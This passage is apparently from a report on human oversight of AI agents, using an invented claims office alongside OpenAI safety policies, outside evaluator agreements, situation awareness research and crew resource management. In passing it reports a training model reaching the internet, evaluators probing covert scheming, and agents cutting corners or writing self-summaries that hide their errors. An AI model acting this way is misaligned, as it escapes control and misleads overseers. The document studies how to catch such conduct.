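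If every step took as long as these targets allow, about an hour would pass between the first sign of trouble and the stop, and the 35 seconds would hardly matter. The response can be faster in practice. In September a model in training reached the internet, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident, the new system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the break-in. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the designers knew what to look for.

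For employees who use long-running agents in their own work, OpenAI describes a monitor that pauses the session when the agent seems to be getting round a restriction. The employee then reviews what happened and may let the agent continue if the monitor was wrong. The employee knows the task best, but is also the person who most wants it finished. Mitchell and colleagues advise that a reviewer shouldn't gain from approving, which would suggest having a second person review the more serious alerts.

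Above the responders, OpenAI wants managers to answer for whole training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers would review the case, such as the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account. The run would pause automatically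 if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

This combines the two cases, as named people are accountable for the run and several others each have a veto. However, everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of models inside and outside the company. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. An internal group of safety leaders may review those judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

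### What outside evaluators may see

Outside evaluators are the layer closest to Laux's institutional distrust, because their employer does not profit from the model. Anthropic, another AI developer, pledged in 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised the same in September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

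In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi quotes the terms for evaluators working inside OpenAI. Depending on what an evaluation needs, they may see versions of a model saved during training, source code, training and test data, and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company's safeguards would detect this.

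Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. It can publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

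thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. The distinction matters for oversight, because an employee can come across a problem that nobody asked about, whereas an evaluator whose access depends on the question has to know roughly where to look. The rule on conversations could also keep out of the reports the kind of fact that explains July, such as who told whom that a run need not stop. Still, the right to publish a refusal gives OpenAI a reason to confirm what is true.

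### Stopping without asking

Who should be able to stop the system depends on the cost of a mistaken stop. Suppose that halting all ten agents in the claims office for 20 minutes delays about 10 claims and costs €100 in idle time and annoyance, and that a seriously faulty agent would do €5,000 of damage in that time. Stopping is then cheaper if the chance of a serious fault is above 2 percent (100 / 5,000). A clerk who stops the agents ten times and is right once costs the office €1,000 and saves it €5,000.

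With figures like these, everyone who watches the agents should be able to stop them without permission, even when unsure. The supervisor should not hold a mistaken stop against them, because a clerk who expects a reprimand will wait too long for more evidence. OpenAI's 30-minute rule follows the same reasoning, since it treats uncertainty as a reason to pause.

Stopping a system can itself be dangerous. Gaube and colleagues note that aircraft can't be parked while controllers sort out a fault, so a controller who switches off a faulty prediction tool has to be able to work without it. Their air traffic example also shows how easily the authority to stop a system can become unclear. One entry allows both controllers and supervisors to disable a malfunctioning system, while another leaves it to supervisors to decide whether to switch systems on or off. A controller with faulty collision warnings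 should not have to work out which entry applies.

Restarting a system needs a stricter rule than stopping it, because the person asking for a restart is often the one who wants the work to continue. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an earlier essay on AI companies' safety rules, proposed that four groups would all have to approve a risky deployment, while any one of them could halt it in an emergency. Its example was the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in 1986 against the advice of engineers who had no veto. The essay concedes that such rules work only if the company intends to follow them.

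### Two approvals, and passing a case up

A second approval makes sense for actions that are hard to undo or that weaken the oversight itself. In the claims office, these would be large payments, restarting a stopped agent, raising the sum that agents may pay out alone, exempting a type of claim from checking, and switching off an alert. Banks have a similar rule that the person who enters a payment may not approve it. For ordinary claims, extra approvals would block too many sound decisions. If three people each had a veto and each wrongly objected to 5 percent of sound decisions, independently of one another, together they would block 14 percent. A company can tolerate that for a few training runs a year, but with 240 claims a day, a backlog would soon build up.

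Other cases should go to someone with more knowledge or authority. A rule for escalating them has to name the event that triggers it, the person who receives the case, the time allowed for an answer, and what happens if none comes. OpenAI's plan includes triggers graded by severity. The automatic pause after an unanswered alert is an example of the last item, which offices easily forget.

If the clerk is to tell the analyst when one agent makes several errors in a shift, the rule should specify how many. Each of the ten agents sends 24 cases a shift. At the usual error rate, 1.2 of them are wrong, and the clerk catches 0.84 of those on average. With a threshold of two caught errors from the same agent, a clerk responsible for five agents would send a report on two shifts out of three even if no agent's error rate had changed, and the analyst would soon stop reading the reports. A threshold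 of four would cause a needless report about once in twenty shifts. But if an agent's error rate suddenly quadrupled, the clerk would catch four errors on that shift only about 44 percent of the time. The analyst therefore also needs the weekly totals, which can reveal smaller or slower changes.

### A role card for the claims office

Gaube and colleagues' template asks for each overseer's skills, authority, responsibilities and aims, including thresholds for decisions and procedures for passing cases up. A card for the person at the desk can be shorter. This one is for the clerk who checks agents 1 to 5, and its sums and times are invented:

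| Entry | Clerk for agents 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| On duty | One name per shift, and one named deputy for breaks |
| Checks | Every decision that agents 1 to 5 send for review |
| Decides alone | Approves, changes or rejects a single decision up to €10,000 |
| Stops without asking | Any of the ten agents, on suspicion |
| Needs a second approval | Decisions above €10,000 |
| May not do | Restart a stopped agent, change an agent's limits or switch off an alert |
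| Tells the supervisor at once | Any stop, and any wrong payment that has already gone out |
| Tells the analyst the same day | Four confirmed errors from one agent in a shift |
| Tells the compliance officer the same day | A refusal that seems to depend on who the customer is |
| If nobody answers in 15 minutes | Stops the agent concerned and calls the supervisor's deputy |
| At the end of the shift | Tells the next clerk which cases are open and which agents are stopped |
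| Answers for | Reading the file before approving, and reporting on time |
| Does not answer for | Errors that the file could not reveal, or delays after a stop |

The supervisor's card would make her answerable for staffing, the time per case and restarting stopped agents, which she and the analyst approve together. The analyst's card would cover the agents' behaviour over weeks and the clerks' hit rates. Both need a deputy, since an agent can go wrong while the analyst is on holiday.

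The office can test the cards before anything goes wrong by writing down a dozen events, such as a sudden rise in refusals, a customer who complains to a newspaper, or an alert at ten minutes to six. For each event, the staff check all the cards to see who has to act first. If they find two names, or none, they rewrite the cards.

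## Keeping a shared picture of what the systems are doing

A role card sets out what a clerk should do about an event, but she can follow it only if she knows the event happened. Suppose the clerk for agents 1 to 5 stops agent 8 while her colleague is at lunch. The colleague comes back, sees no new cases from agent 8 and assumes it has had a quiet hour. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists overlooked indicators and miscommunication while conditions are changing among the leading causes of errors and accidents. An office with several overseers has to decide who needs to know what, and how they will be told.

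### Three levels of awareness

The standard definition of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review for the American military, adopts it. Endsley distinguishes three levels, each of which builds on the one before:

- Perception is noticing the relevant facts. The clerk sees that agent 4 has refused six of its last eight claims for burst pipes.
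- Comprehension is understanding what the facts mean. She connects the refusals with new policy wording that the office loaded at 13:00, and realises that the agent is applying an exclusion for slow leaks to pipes that burst.
- Projection is foreseeing what will happen next. She works out that the agent will refuse more of these claims, and that the refusal letters go out at 20:00.

Awareness can break down at any level, and the remedy depends on which. A clerk who never sees the refusals needs a better display. One who sees them but doesn't understand them needs to know more about policies or about the agent. One who understands the fault but not the deadline needs the posting time on her screen.

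Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed at San Francisco in July 2013 mostly because the pilots misunderstood what the aircraft was doing. The airport's vertical guidance for instrument landings was out of service, so the pilots had to control their descent themselves. They believed the automatic throttle would maintain the aircraft's speed, but it had stopped doing so. The National Research Council's *Complex Operational Decision Making in Networked Systems of Humans and Machines* (2014) names incomplete communication and awareness of the state of the aircraft and its automation as a factor in the crash.

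The National Academies cite a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, from several fields, where situation awareness predicted performance. We can't infer from this count how strong the link is, or that raising awareness would by itself improve performance, since skilled people may be better at both.

The more reliable automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know of critical information, according to the National Academies. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises earlier studies as showing that more automation improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but that people recover less well when it fails. As an office's agents improve, its clerks are therefore likely to know less about what the agents are doing, unless the office acts to prevent this.

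### What the members have to agree on

The National Academies distinguish team situation awareness from shared situation awareness. Team situation awareness is the degree to which each member knows what they need to know for their own job. If the analyst knows about the new policy wording but the clerk who needs it doesn't, team situation awareness is incomplete. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which members have the same picture of the facts that their jobs have in common.

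A team can therefore share awareness without everyone knowing everything. The compliance officer needs to know that agent 4 is refusing burst-pipe claims, but not how many cases are waiting at the clerks' desks. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025), which draws on interviews with 16 people who had worked repeatedly with robots, calls the ideal of knowing everything at all times problematic. The information each person needs changes with the conditions, the task, and their teammates' roles and abilities.

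The shared picture also has to be accurate. If two clerks both believe agent 4 is still stopped when someone has restarted it, neither will correct the other.

### Awareness spread over people and tools

In 2006 the ergonomist Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed a rival account, distributed situation awareness, which treats awareness as a property of the whole working system, including its displays, documents and software, rather than of the individuals in it. Each person or tool holds part of the information the system needs. These parts must be compatible but need not be the same, and the system works well when information reaches whoever needs it at the right time.

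On this account, nobody in the claims office has to remember which agents are stopped, because the control software keeps the list. The clerk can also see a refusal as a customer who should have been paid while the analyst sees it as another data point in a rising trend, and getting them to see it the same way would be wasted effort.

Endsley objects that a display or document holds information without being aware of anything. A list of stopped agents prevents no errors if nobody reads it. This objection is compatible with the distributed account, which is mainly about whether information gets through, but it matters in practice because a clerk will only look something up if she already suspects there is something to find.

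A designer following Endsley's account would work out what each person must know, build a display around that, and then test whether people know it. A designer following Stanton's would trace where each fact is stored and how it travels, and look for routes that depend on one person or one program. In the claims office, this tracing might show that the clerks learn of changes to policy wording only from the analyst, who doesn't work on Fridays. It would be sensible to use both methods, and to require people to keep a fact in mind only if somebody may have to act on it before there is time to look it up.

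### From role cards to a common display

An office can work out its common display from the role cards in four steps:

1. For each role, list its decisions, and then the facts that each decision requires at all three levels. The clerk's power to stop an agent requires her to know what it has recently decided, whether anything has changed that would explain it, and when its next action becomes irreversible.
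2. Compare the lists and mark the facts that appear on more than one.
3. Put the facts that everyone needs on one display that everyone can see, and leave the rest on the screens of the people who need them.
4. Agree that whoever learns of a change that the display doesn't show says it aloud, or writes it in a common channel if the team sits in different rooms.

For the claims office, the comparison might look like this:

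| Fact | Clerks | Analyst | Supervisor | Compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents are stopped, since when and why | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changes today to policy wording, limits or software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusals by type of claim, compared with last month | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cases waiting, and the longest wait | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Each clerk's hit rate | No | Yes | Yes | No |
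| The documents in an open claim | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the top three rows belong on the common display, because adding the other three would make it harder to read for people who don't need them. The National Academies advise designers to fit displays to each role but also let people switch on a view of what a colleague sees and what it means for the colleague's work. After a complaint, the compliance officer could use such a view to open the documents in a claim.

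Overseers mostly need to tell each other about changes in their intentions and doubts. The display shows that agent 4 is stopped, but not that the clerk distrusts agent 2 as well, or that the analyst has promised an answer by five o'clock. The National Research Council sums up the problem as what to tell, whom to tell and when. It also says that members should speak up when they near the limits of their own capacity, so that others can help or at least treat their results with more caution. Exchange with other overseers was one of four needs of people overseeing AI that Faas and colleagues identified in their grading workshops.

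An error in a shared display misleads everyone at once. The National Academies warn that an adversary may tamper with the data behind a display as well as shut it down. The analyst in the claims office should therefore take her figures from the payment records rather than the display, so that at least one person would notice a discrepancy.

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), participants made decisions alongside a program that was always right in the first phase. Those who could see the state of the environment agreed with the program 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 85 percent for those who couldn't. But with the accurate program's help, those who lacked this information seemed to perform as well as those who had it. So as long as the system is right, an office can't tell from good results whether its overseers understand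 the situation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* reports that displays that make a system's workings visible tend to improve awareness, but some have added to the mental load or helped with one task and not another.

### What AI agents change

A gauge shows a machine's present state, but an AI agent leaves a record of everything it did, which may run to dozens of steps for a single claim. Suppose an agent takes 60 steps per claim, such as opening a file, searching the policy or writing to the customer. A clerk with 3 minutes per claim has 3 seconds to read each step, and the ten agents produce 14,400 steps in a shift, so nobody can keep up by reading them all.

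Passi and Singh describe failures that are easy to miss in such a record. An agent may lose track of an earlier decision, overlook how two parts of a task are related, or cut corners to finish, and the result can still look like a success. An office can make these failures easier to find by having software flag items such as failed searches, changes of plan, required documents that the agent never opened, and irreversible actions.

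Where agents work too fast even for that, the National Academies use the term "on-the-loop". People are not expected to step in before an error happens, but they may be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves afterwards. The clerks then need a display that shows patterns over an hour.

The most tempting way to shorten the reading is to rely on the summaries that agents write of their own work, but this lets the agent determine what its overseer sees. Suppose that in 4 of the day's 12 wrong decisions, the summary omits the fact that would reveal the mistake. Clerks who read only summaries cannot catch those 4. If they catch 70 percent of the other 8, they stop 5.6 errors, or 47 percent of the total. Equally skilled clerks who read the files would stop 8.4.

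Besides leaving things out, a fluent summary can make people less watchful. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, argues that overseers may relax when a language model appears to monitor itself, as if they had a thoughtful co-supervisor. If they then discover that the monitoring is unreliable, their job gets harder, because they distrust the output but can't immediately see what is wrong with it. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits the behavior of Skitka's students, who stopped looking at the gauges once they had an aid.

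One remedy is to have ordinary software compile a list from the record and put it beside each summary. The list shows which files the agent opened, which sums it changed, and what it sent to whom. If the summary mentions the photographs but the list shows that the agent never opened them, the clerk knows where to start checking. The record has to come from the servers the agent runs on, because a record that the agent writes itself has the same weakness as the summary.

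When several agents work on one task, the result can be wrong even if each agent does its part properly. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* includes a vignette, "Three cooks, one broth", in which every sub-agent optimises its own piece and produces a valid output. In the claims office, agent 2 might ask a customer for a photograph and allow her 14 days to send it, while agent 7 closes any claim that has been inactive for 24 hours. Both agents follow their instructions, and the customer receives a refusal the next morning for failing to reply.

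The two clerks can also miss the fault, because the one responsible for agent 2 sees a reasonable request and the one responsible for agent 7 sees a claim closed according to the rule. To catch it, somebody has to follow a claim from one agent to the next. The common display could show, for each pair of agents, how many claims passed between them and how many of those ended in a refusal. A sudden rise would give both clerks a reason to ask each other what happened.

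### What a handover has to carry across

All of this knowledge can be lost when the clerks go home at six o'clock. The National Academies list working in different shifts among the conditions that make it hard for a team to maintain awareness, because people who join and leave at different times need frequent, efficient updates.

Hospitals have the same problem when one doctor takes over another's patients, and researchers have tested a solution on a large scale. I-PASS is a fixed order for a handover, and its letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the doctor taking over repeats back the main points. In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues reported the results of introducing it for trainee doctors at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. The programme also included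 communication training, observation with feedback from senior doctors, and a campaign to keep the habit going.

The researchers compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the change:

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent, or about one fewer harmed patient per 71 admissions. The doctors' spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, and it would probably have fallen too if the improvement had come from healthier patients or a less strict count of harm.

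The study had no control group over the same period, so something else may have contributed to the fall in errors. Errors dropped significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The design can't separate the effect of the fixed order from the effects of the training and feedback, so an office that copied only the five letters could not count on the same result. The study is still strong evidence by the standards of this subject because it counted real errors in real work.

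### Handing over in the claims office

A handover of agents can follow the same order, with the state of the agents in place of the patient's illness:

1. Fifteen minutes before the end of the shift, the outgoing clerk fills in the note and stops taking new cases.
2. Both clerks look at the common display together. The outgoing clerk goes through the agents with the worst problem first, because attention is best at the start and the talk may be cut short.
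3. She names each open task, the person who has it and the time by which they must finish.
4. She describes what might go wrong in the next few hours and what she would do about it.
5. The incoming clerk repeats the main points in her own words, asks questions, and checks the status of any stopped agent in the control software herself.
6. Both enter the time of the handover in the log. Until then the outgoing clerk remains responsible.

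Here is a note for the evening when agent 4 went wrong:

| Part | Entry, clerk for agents 1 to 5, 17:45 |
|---|---|
| State of the agents | Agent 4 stopped since 15:40. Agent 2 under suspicion. Agents 1, 3 and 5 normal |
| What happened | New wording on water damage loaded at 13:00. Since then agent 4 has refused 6 of 8 burst-pipe claims. Four refusals confirmed wrong, two not yet reread. Agent 2 uses the same wording but has had only one such claim, which it decided correctly |
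| To do | Reread the two refusals: incoming clerk, by 19:00. Hold all six refusal letters before the 20:00 post: supervisor's deputy, told at 15:45, not yet confirmed. Find the cause: analyst, tomorrow by 10:00 |
| If this happens | If agent 2 refuses a burst-pipe claim, stop it and tell the deputy. If the deputy has not confirmed the hold by 19:15, call again |
| Repeated back | Agent 4 stays off. Two files to reread. Letters not yet safe. Status of agent 4 checked at 17:52 |

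The most useful words in the note are "not yet confirmed". Without them, the incoming clerk would probably assume that someone had already dealt with the letters. The entry under "If this happens" passes on the outgoing clerk's projection, which no display would show. The rules for passing a case up still apply to anything the note doesn't cover.

Handovers take little staff time compared with what they protect. If two clerks spend ten minutes on each, a seat with three shifts a day uses one paid hour on handovers. Shifts of 12 hours, like those of Aurora's remote operators, would cut this to 40 minutes and remove one chance to lose information, but keep tired people at the desk for longer.

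### Pausing a simulation to ask questions

Managers can't tell how much overseers know by watching them, and overseers' ratings of themselves are not much better. Endsley developed a more direct method in the 1980s, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Participants work through a simulated scenario, which the experimenter freezes at moments they can't predict. The experimenter blanks the screens, asks questions about the situation and compares the answers with what was true at that moment. The scenario then resumes.

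The questions come from the lists of what each role must know. A test for the claims office could include these:

| Level | Question | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which agents are stopped? | Everyone |
| Perception | Which type of claim has agent 4 refused most often in the last hour? | Clerk for agents 1 to 5, analyst |
| Comprehension | What changed today that could explain the refusals? | Everyone |
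| Comprehension | Which other agents could have the same fault? | Clerks, analyst |
| Projection | If nobody acts, when will the first wrong letter go out? | Everyone |
| Projection | Will the queue be longer or shorter in half an hour? | Clerks, supervisor |

Shared awareness can be measured by asking two people the same questions and counting the ones both get right. Suppose the office asks both clerks the same ten questions. Both are right on six, only the first clerk is right on two, only the second is right on one, and both give the same wrong answer to the last. They agree on seven questions, but their shared awareness is six out of ten. On the three questions that only one clerk got right, that clerk's knowledge didn't reach the other, so the office should look at what people say to each other and what the display shows. For the question both got wrong in the same way, the office should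 check the display itself.

Ten questions are too few to judge anyone. A clerk who gets eight right could, allowing for chance, have a true score anywhere between about 45 and 97 percent. An office needs dozens of questions over several sessions, and it should vary them because people start to memorise whatever they expect to be asked about at the next pause.

From the distributed point of view, blanking the screens is a mistake because it tests memory, while the real job allows people to look things up. A clerk who can't recall how many cases are waiting is no worse off if they can find out in a second. A variant called the Situation Present Assessment Method leaves the screens on and times the replies, although a slow reply may only mean that the person was busy. For the claims office, it makes sense to blank the screens when testing facts that a clerk needs in order to suspect a problem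 at all, and to leave them on for the rest.

Many studies use ratings instead, because they need no simulator that can stop. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, people rate how well they understood the situation, how much it demanded of their attention and how much attention they had to give:

awareness score = understanding − (demand − supply)

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) used this scale with 18 people who supervised ground and aerial vehicles. The scale measures how well informed people feel, which matters for their confidence and stress. But overseers don't know what they have missed. A clerk who had not noticed agent 4's refusals would give herself an excellent score if demand was low and she had attention to spare.

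## Teamwork training from aviation and medicine

Questioning two clerks during a paused simulation may reveal that only one knew about the wrong refusals, but it doesn't teach that clerk to tell the other. Airlines have taught crews skills like this since the 1980s, calling the training crew resource management. The general term is team resource management, which means training a group to use all its people, information and equipment. Hospitals, shipping companies, oil platforms and nuclear plants have since adopted versions of it.

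### How airlines came to teach teamwork

In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 were busy with a landing gear indicator light. None of them noticed that the autopilot was no longer holding altitude, and the aircraft flew into the Florida Everglades. Six years later, United Airlines flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its crew worked on a landing gear problem, and crashed when it ran out of fuel. The captain's colleagues knew that fuel was low but didn't warn him forcefully enough to make him act.

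*Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, a 2018 paper by Shively, Lachter and colleagues from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes how the aviation industry came to develop teamwork training. By the 1970s, mechanical failures had become so rare that most new accidents involved the crew. Airlines had long favoured captains who decided alone, and larger crews had not changed this. A simulator study then suggested that a crew's performance was related to how the captain led and communicated, and in the 1980s industry and government developed a training method together.

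Early courses borrowed from business schools and assessed pilots' personality and leadership style. Pilots disliked them, and their personality scores were no help in deciding what to do differently on the next flight. Over about two decades, airlines switched to teaching behaviours that an instructor can see and mark. Crews practise these in a full flight simulator together with their technical skills.

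Current courses also assume that everyone makes mistakes. Earlier pilots had to appear nearly perfect, so they tended to play down their errors. Crews now learn to name likely dangers in advance, correct errors early, and return the aircraft to a safe state if they notice an error too late. A first officer who expects errors can point one out without accusing anyone.

### What crews learn to do

Five of the skills matter most for people who watch a system together:

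- In a briefing, the crew agree on a plan and on the likely dangers. A captain might mention before take-off that the first officer is new and that there are storms on the route, and say what the crew will do about each.
- Dividing the workload means moving tasks when one person has too many. If something breaks, the captain may ask the first officer to handle the radio as well as fly, which leaves the captain free to run the checklist and look for another airport.
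- Checking each other follows a routine of saying, verifying and monitoring. The pilot who is flying says that she is about to change the autopilot's mode. Her colleague confirms that this fits the plan, she makes the change, and both watch whether the aircraft responds as expected.
- Speaking up to a senior means offering information that nobody asked for. A first officer who sees the fuel running low gives the captain the figure, and tries again in other words or with a touch on the shoulder until the captain responds.
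- Confirming a message means repeating it to the sender. If one pilot hears a clearance to 27,000 feet and the other hears 26,000, the repetition exposes the difference.

### Whether the training works

Researchers often judge training at four levels: whether people liked it, what they learned, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organisation gets better results, which for an airline means better safety.

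*Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 published evaluations from aviation, medicine, shipping, nuclear power and the offshore oil industry. Trainees generally liked the courses, but the effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers couldn't establish whether safety had improved. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) pooled the 16 evaluations that met its criteria. *State of science* (Roberts, Webster and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on teams, cites this analysis as showing significant gains in knowledge, attitudes and behaviour. The 2008 analysis didn't cover accidents.

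There is more data from health care. *Saving Lives* (Hughes, Gregory and colleagues, 2016) pooled studies of team training in health care and found improvements at all four levels, with effect sizes between 0.37 and 0.89. An effect size here is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. At 0.37, the average trained person does better than about 64 percent of untrained people, and at 0.89, better than about 81 percent. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Team training for healthcare staff can reduce patient death, medical errors*, the analysis covered 129 studies with 23,018 participants, and training reduced deaths by 15 percent and medical errors by 19 percent.

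McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues included only controlled experiments in *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (2017), and still found medium-sized gains in teamwork and performance across 72 interventions with 8,439 people. The better behaviour is therefore unlikely to be due to weak study designs alone. However, lectures without practice did not significantly improve teamwork, and Roberts and colleagues consider simulation the best-supported method.

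Contrary to common advice, programmes that included feedback did less well than those without it in the analysis by Hughes and colleagues. But the programmes may have differed in other ways, and Roberts and colleagues cite another analysis in which structured debriefings after an event improved team performance by about 25 percent. An office therefore has no good reason to drop debriefings.

### Surgery in the veterans' hospitals

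The largest single study of how teamwork training affects safety is *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010), by Neily, Mills and colleagues. It analysed 182,409 operations at 108 hospitals that the American government runs for military veterans. Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge each other about risks and to use a checklist to guide briefings before each operation and debriefings afterwards. Coaches interviewed each team by telephone every quarter for a year.

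| | 74 trained hospitals | 34 hospitals not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 operations, before | 17 | 15 |
| Deaths per 1,000 operations, after | 14 | 14 |
| Change | 18% lower | 7% lower |
| Range allowing for chance | 9% to 24% lower | 20% lower to 6% higher |

If the training caused the whole difference between the two groups, it prevented about 2 deaths per 1,000 operations. The briefings are a plausible explanation, since teams reported discovering during them that a patient was on blood thinners or that the right implant size wasn't available.

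But the trained hospitals started with more deaths, and both groups ended at 14 per 1,000 operations. Hospitals that have had a bad year often improve the next year anyway. Neily and colleagues therefore compared hospitals with similar starting points, and the fall was still about 50 percent greater with training. Each additional quarter in the programme was also associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. Matching can only correct for measured differences, however. Regional directors chose their training dates partly by how ready their hospitals were, so better-organised hospitals may have gone first. Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011), in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity*, also found fewer complications, but they used data from the same study, so this is not independent confirmation.

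Only one of the three mortality studies in *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* was a randomised trial, and it was too imprecise to settle whether training reduces deaths. Deaths fell in both groups, and the results were compatible with anything from 62 percent lower to 72 percent higher odds of death with training. In another of the three studies, mortality fell from 2.7 to 1 percent nine months after the training but rose to 1.5 percent a year later, so some of the benefit may fade.

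Airlines would struggle to show that training prevents accidents, because accidents are so rare. If one flight in a million had a fatal accident and training prevented 15 percent of them, then by a rough calculation a study would need about 650 million flights with trained crews and as many without to have a good chance of detecting the effect. That is far more than the world's airlines fly in a decade. Detecting the same reduction in surgical deaths, starting from 17 per 1,000, would take about 37,000 operations in each group.

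### Automation as a member of the crew

Shively and colleagues argue that automation now handles enough cognitive work to count as a member of the team, so crew resource management should cover it.

A working agreement, like a standard operating procedure, sets out in advance who does what and under which conditions. For example, the automation may follow the planned route alone unless it detects a hazard, in which case it must alert the pilot, who decides whether to proceed. The agreement can also limit interruptions, for instance by having the automation propose a new route only if it would reduce risk or cost by more than a set amount. Otherwise, it would interrupt the crew whenever the wind shifted.

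Two-way communication lets the pilot and the automation share information that only one of them has. If a passenger falls ill, the pilot may know which airport has a good hospital nearby, and needs a way to enter that. The automation has to show the options it considered, its reasons and its level of confidence. Shively and colleagues also suggest a scratch pad where the pilot can enter their own plan and get an estimate of its risk, fuel use and arrival time.

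The monitoring would also go both ways. Software might track the pilot's actions, heart rate and gaze, and take control of the aircraft in an extreme case, such as the pilot losing consciousness. Otherwise, the pilot would remain in command. This is a design proposal, and the paper reports no experiment on whether crews trained this way fly more safely.

### A colleague, or something to check

Shively and colleagues hope that people will eventually be able to trust an automated teammate in many of the ways they trust another person. That trust could get in the way of an overseer's job, which is to find out when the system is wrong. People give colleagues the benefit of the doubt, and crew resource management encourages them to stay open to persuasion. A human colleague also has a reputation to lose and can be disciplined, unlike an AI agent. Skitka's students and Chiang's groups already relied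 too readily on the machine, and teaching overseers to see it as a colleague might make such over-reliance worse.

Crew resource management assumes that everyone errs, and it trains pilots to verify each other's actions aloud, including the captain's, rather than take a colleague's word. Shively and colleagues want pilots to be able to examine the automation's reasoning and to be thoroughly trained in its limits. Working agreements and a way to question the system are useful to an overseer whether or not anyone calls the system a teammate.

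That reply holds for checking, but much less for authority. The proposal would let a working agreement move tasks to the automation when the pilot is overloaded, which is sensible in an aircraft because it has to keep flying. In the claims office, the agents would approve more of their own decisions just when the clerks have the least time to look at them. Claims can wait, so the office should slow the agents down instead. An office that adopts the NASA ideas should keep the agreements and the two-way channel, but use the language of teamwork only for its people.

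### What carries over to AI oversight

Briefings need the least change. At the start of a shift, the staff say which agents are stopped, what the office has changed since yesterday and which claims they expect to go wrong. Pilots brief for one aircraft of a type they know, while an update can change the behaviour of ten agents overnight, so the staff's briefing has to focus on what is new, and somebody has to find that out beforehand. Five minutes at each end of the shift takes two clerks 20 minutes in total, about as long as checking 7 of the day's 240 cases.

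Dividing the workload depends on people admitting early that they are falling behind, and that habit transfers well to overseeing AI. But a second clerk can't keep up with software that speeds up, so the overseers also need to control how fast work arrives. If 20 cases are waiting and 30 more arrive each hour, two clerks who can together check 40 an hour need two hours to clear the backlog. If they pause the agents, they need half an hour.

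The routine of saying, verifying and monitoring suits actions an overseer takes on the system, such as restarting an agent or raising its payment limit. It is less suitable for judging the agent's work, because the first person supplies the answer, as a pilot does by saying "I intend to turn right" and as the nurses did in their primed checks. For a doubtful claim, the first clerk should ask an open question, such as "What does the policy pay for this?", without giving her own figure.

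An agent's written reasons can also prime a clerk, and more persuasively than an altimeter reading, so the second clerk should read them last. Agents take far too many steps for anyone to verify each one aloud, so the software should make them announce a step and wait for a check only if the step can't be undone.

Speaking up is harder when the clerk has to contradict a system that her manager chose and that is right 95 percent of the time. She can practise a short script that states the fact, the worry, the request and the deadline: "Agent 4 has refused six of eight burst-pipe claims since one o'clock. I think it is misreading the new wording. Please hold the letters before the eight o'clock post." If she raises her doubt with the agent instead, it may defend its decisions convincingly, so her objection should stand until a person has checked a document. Nobody knows whether such practice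 would make clerks better at spotting wrong decisions or only more likely to object to everything, so an office should track their false-alarm rate as well as their hit rate.

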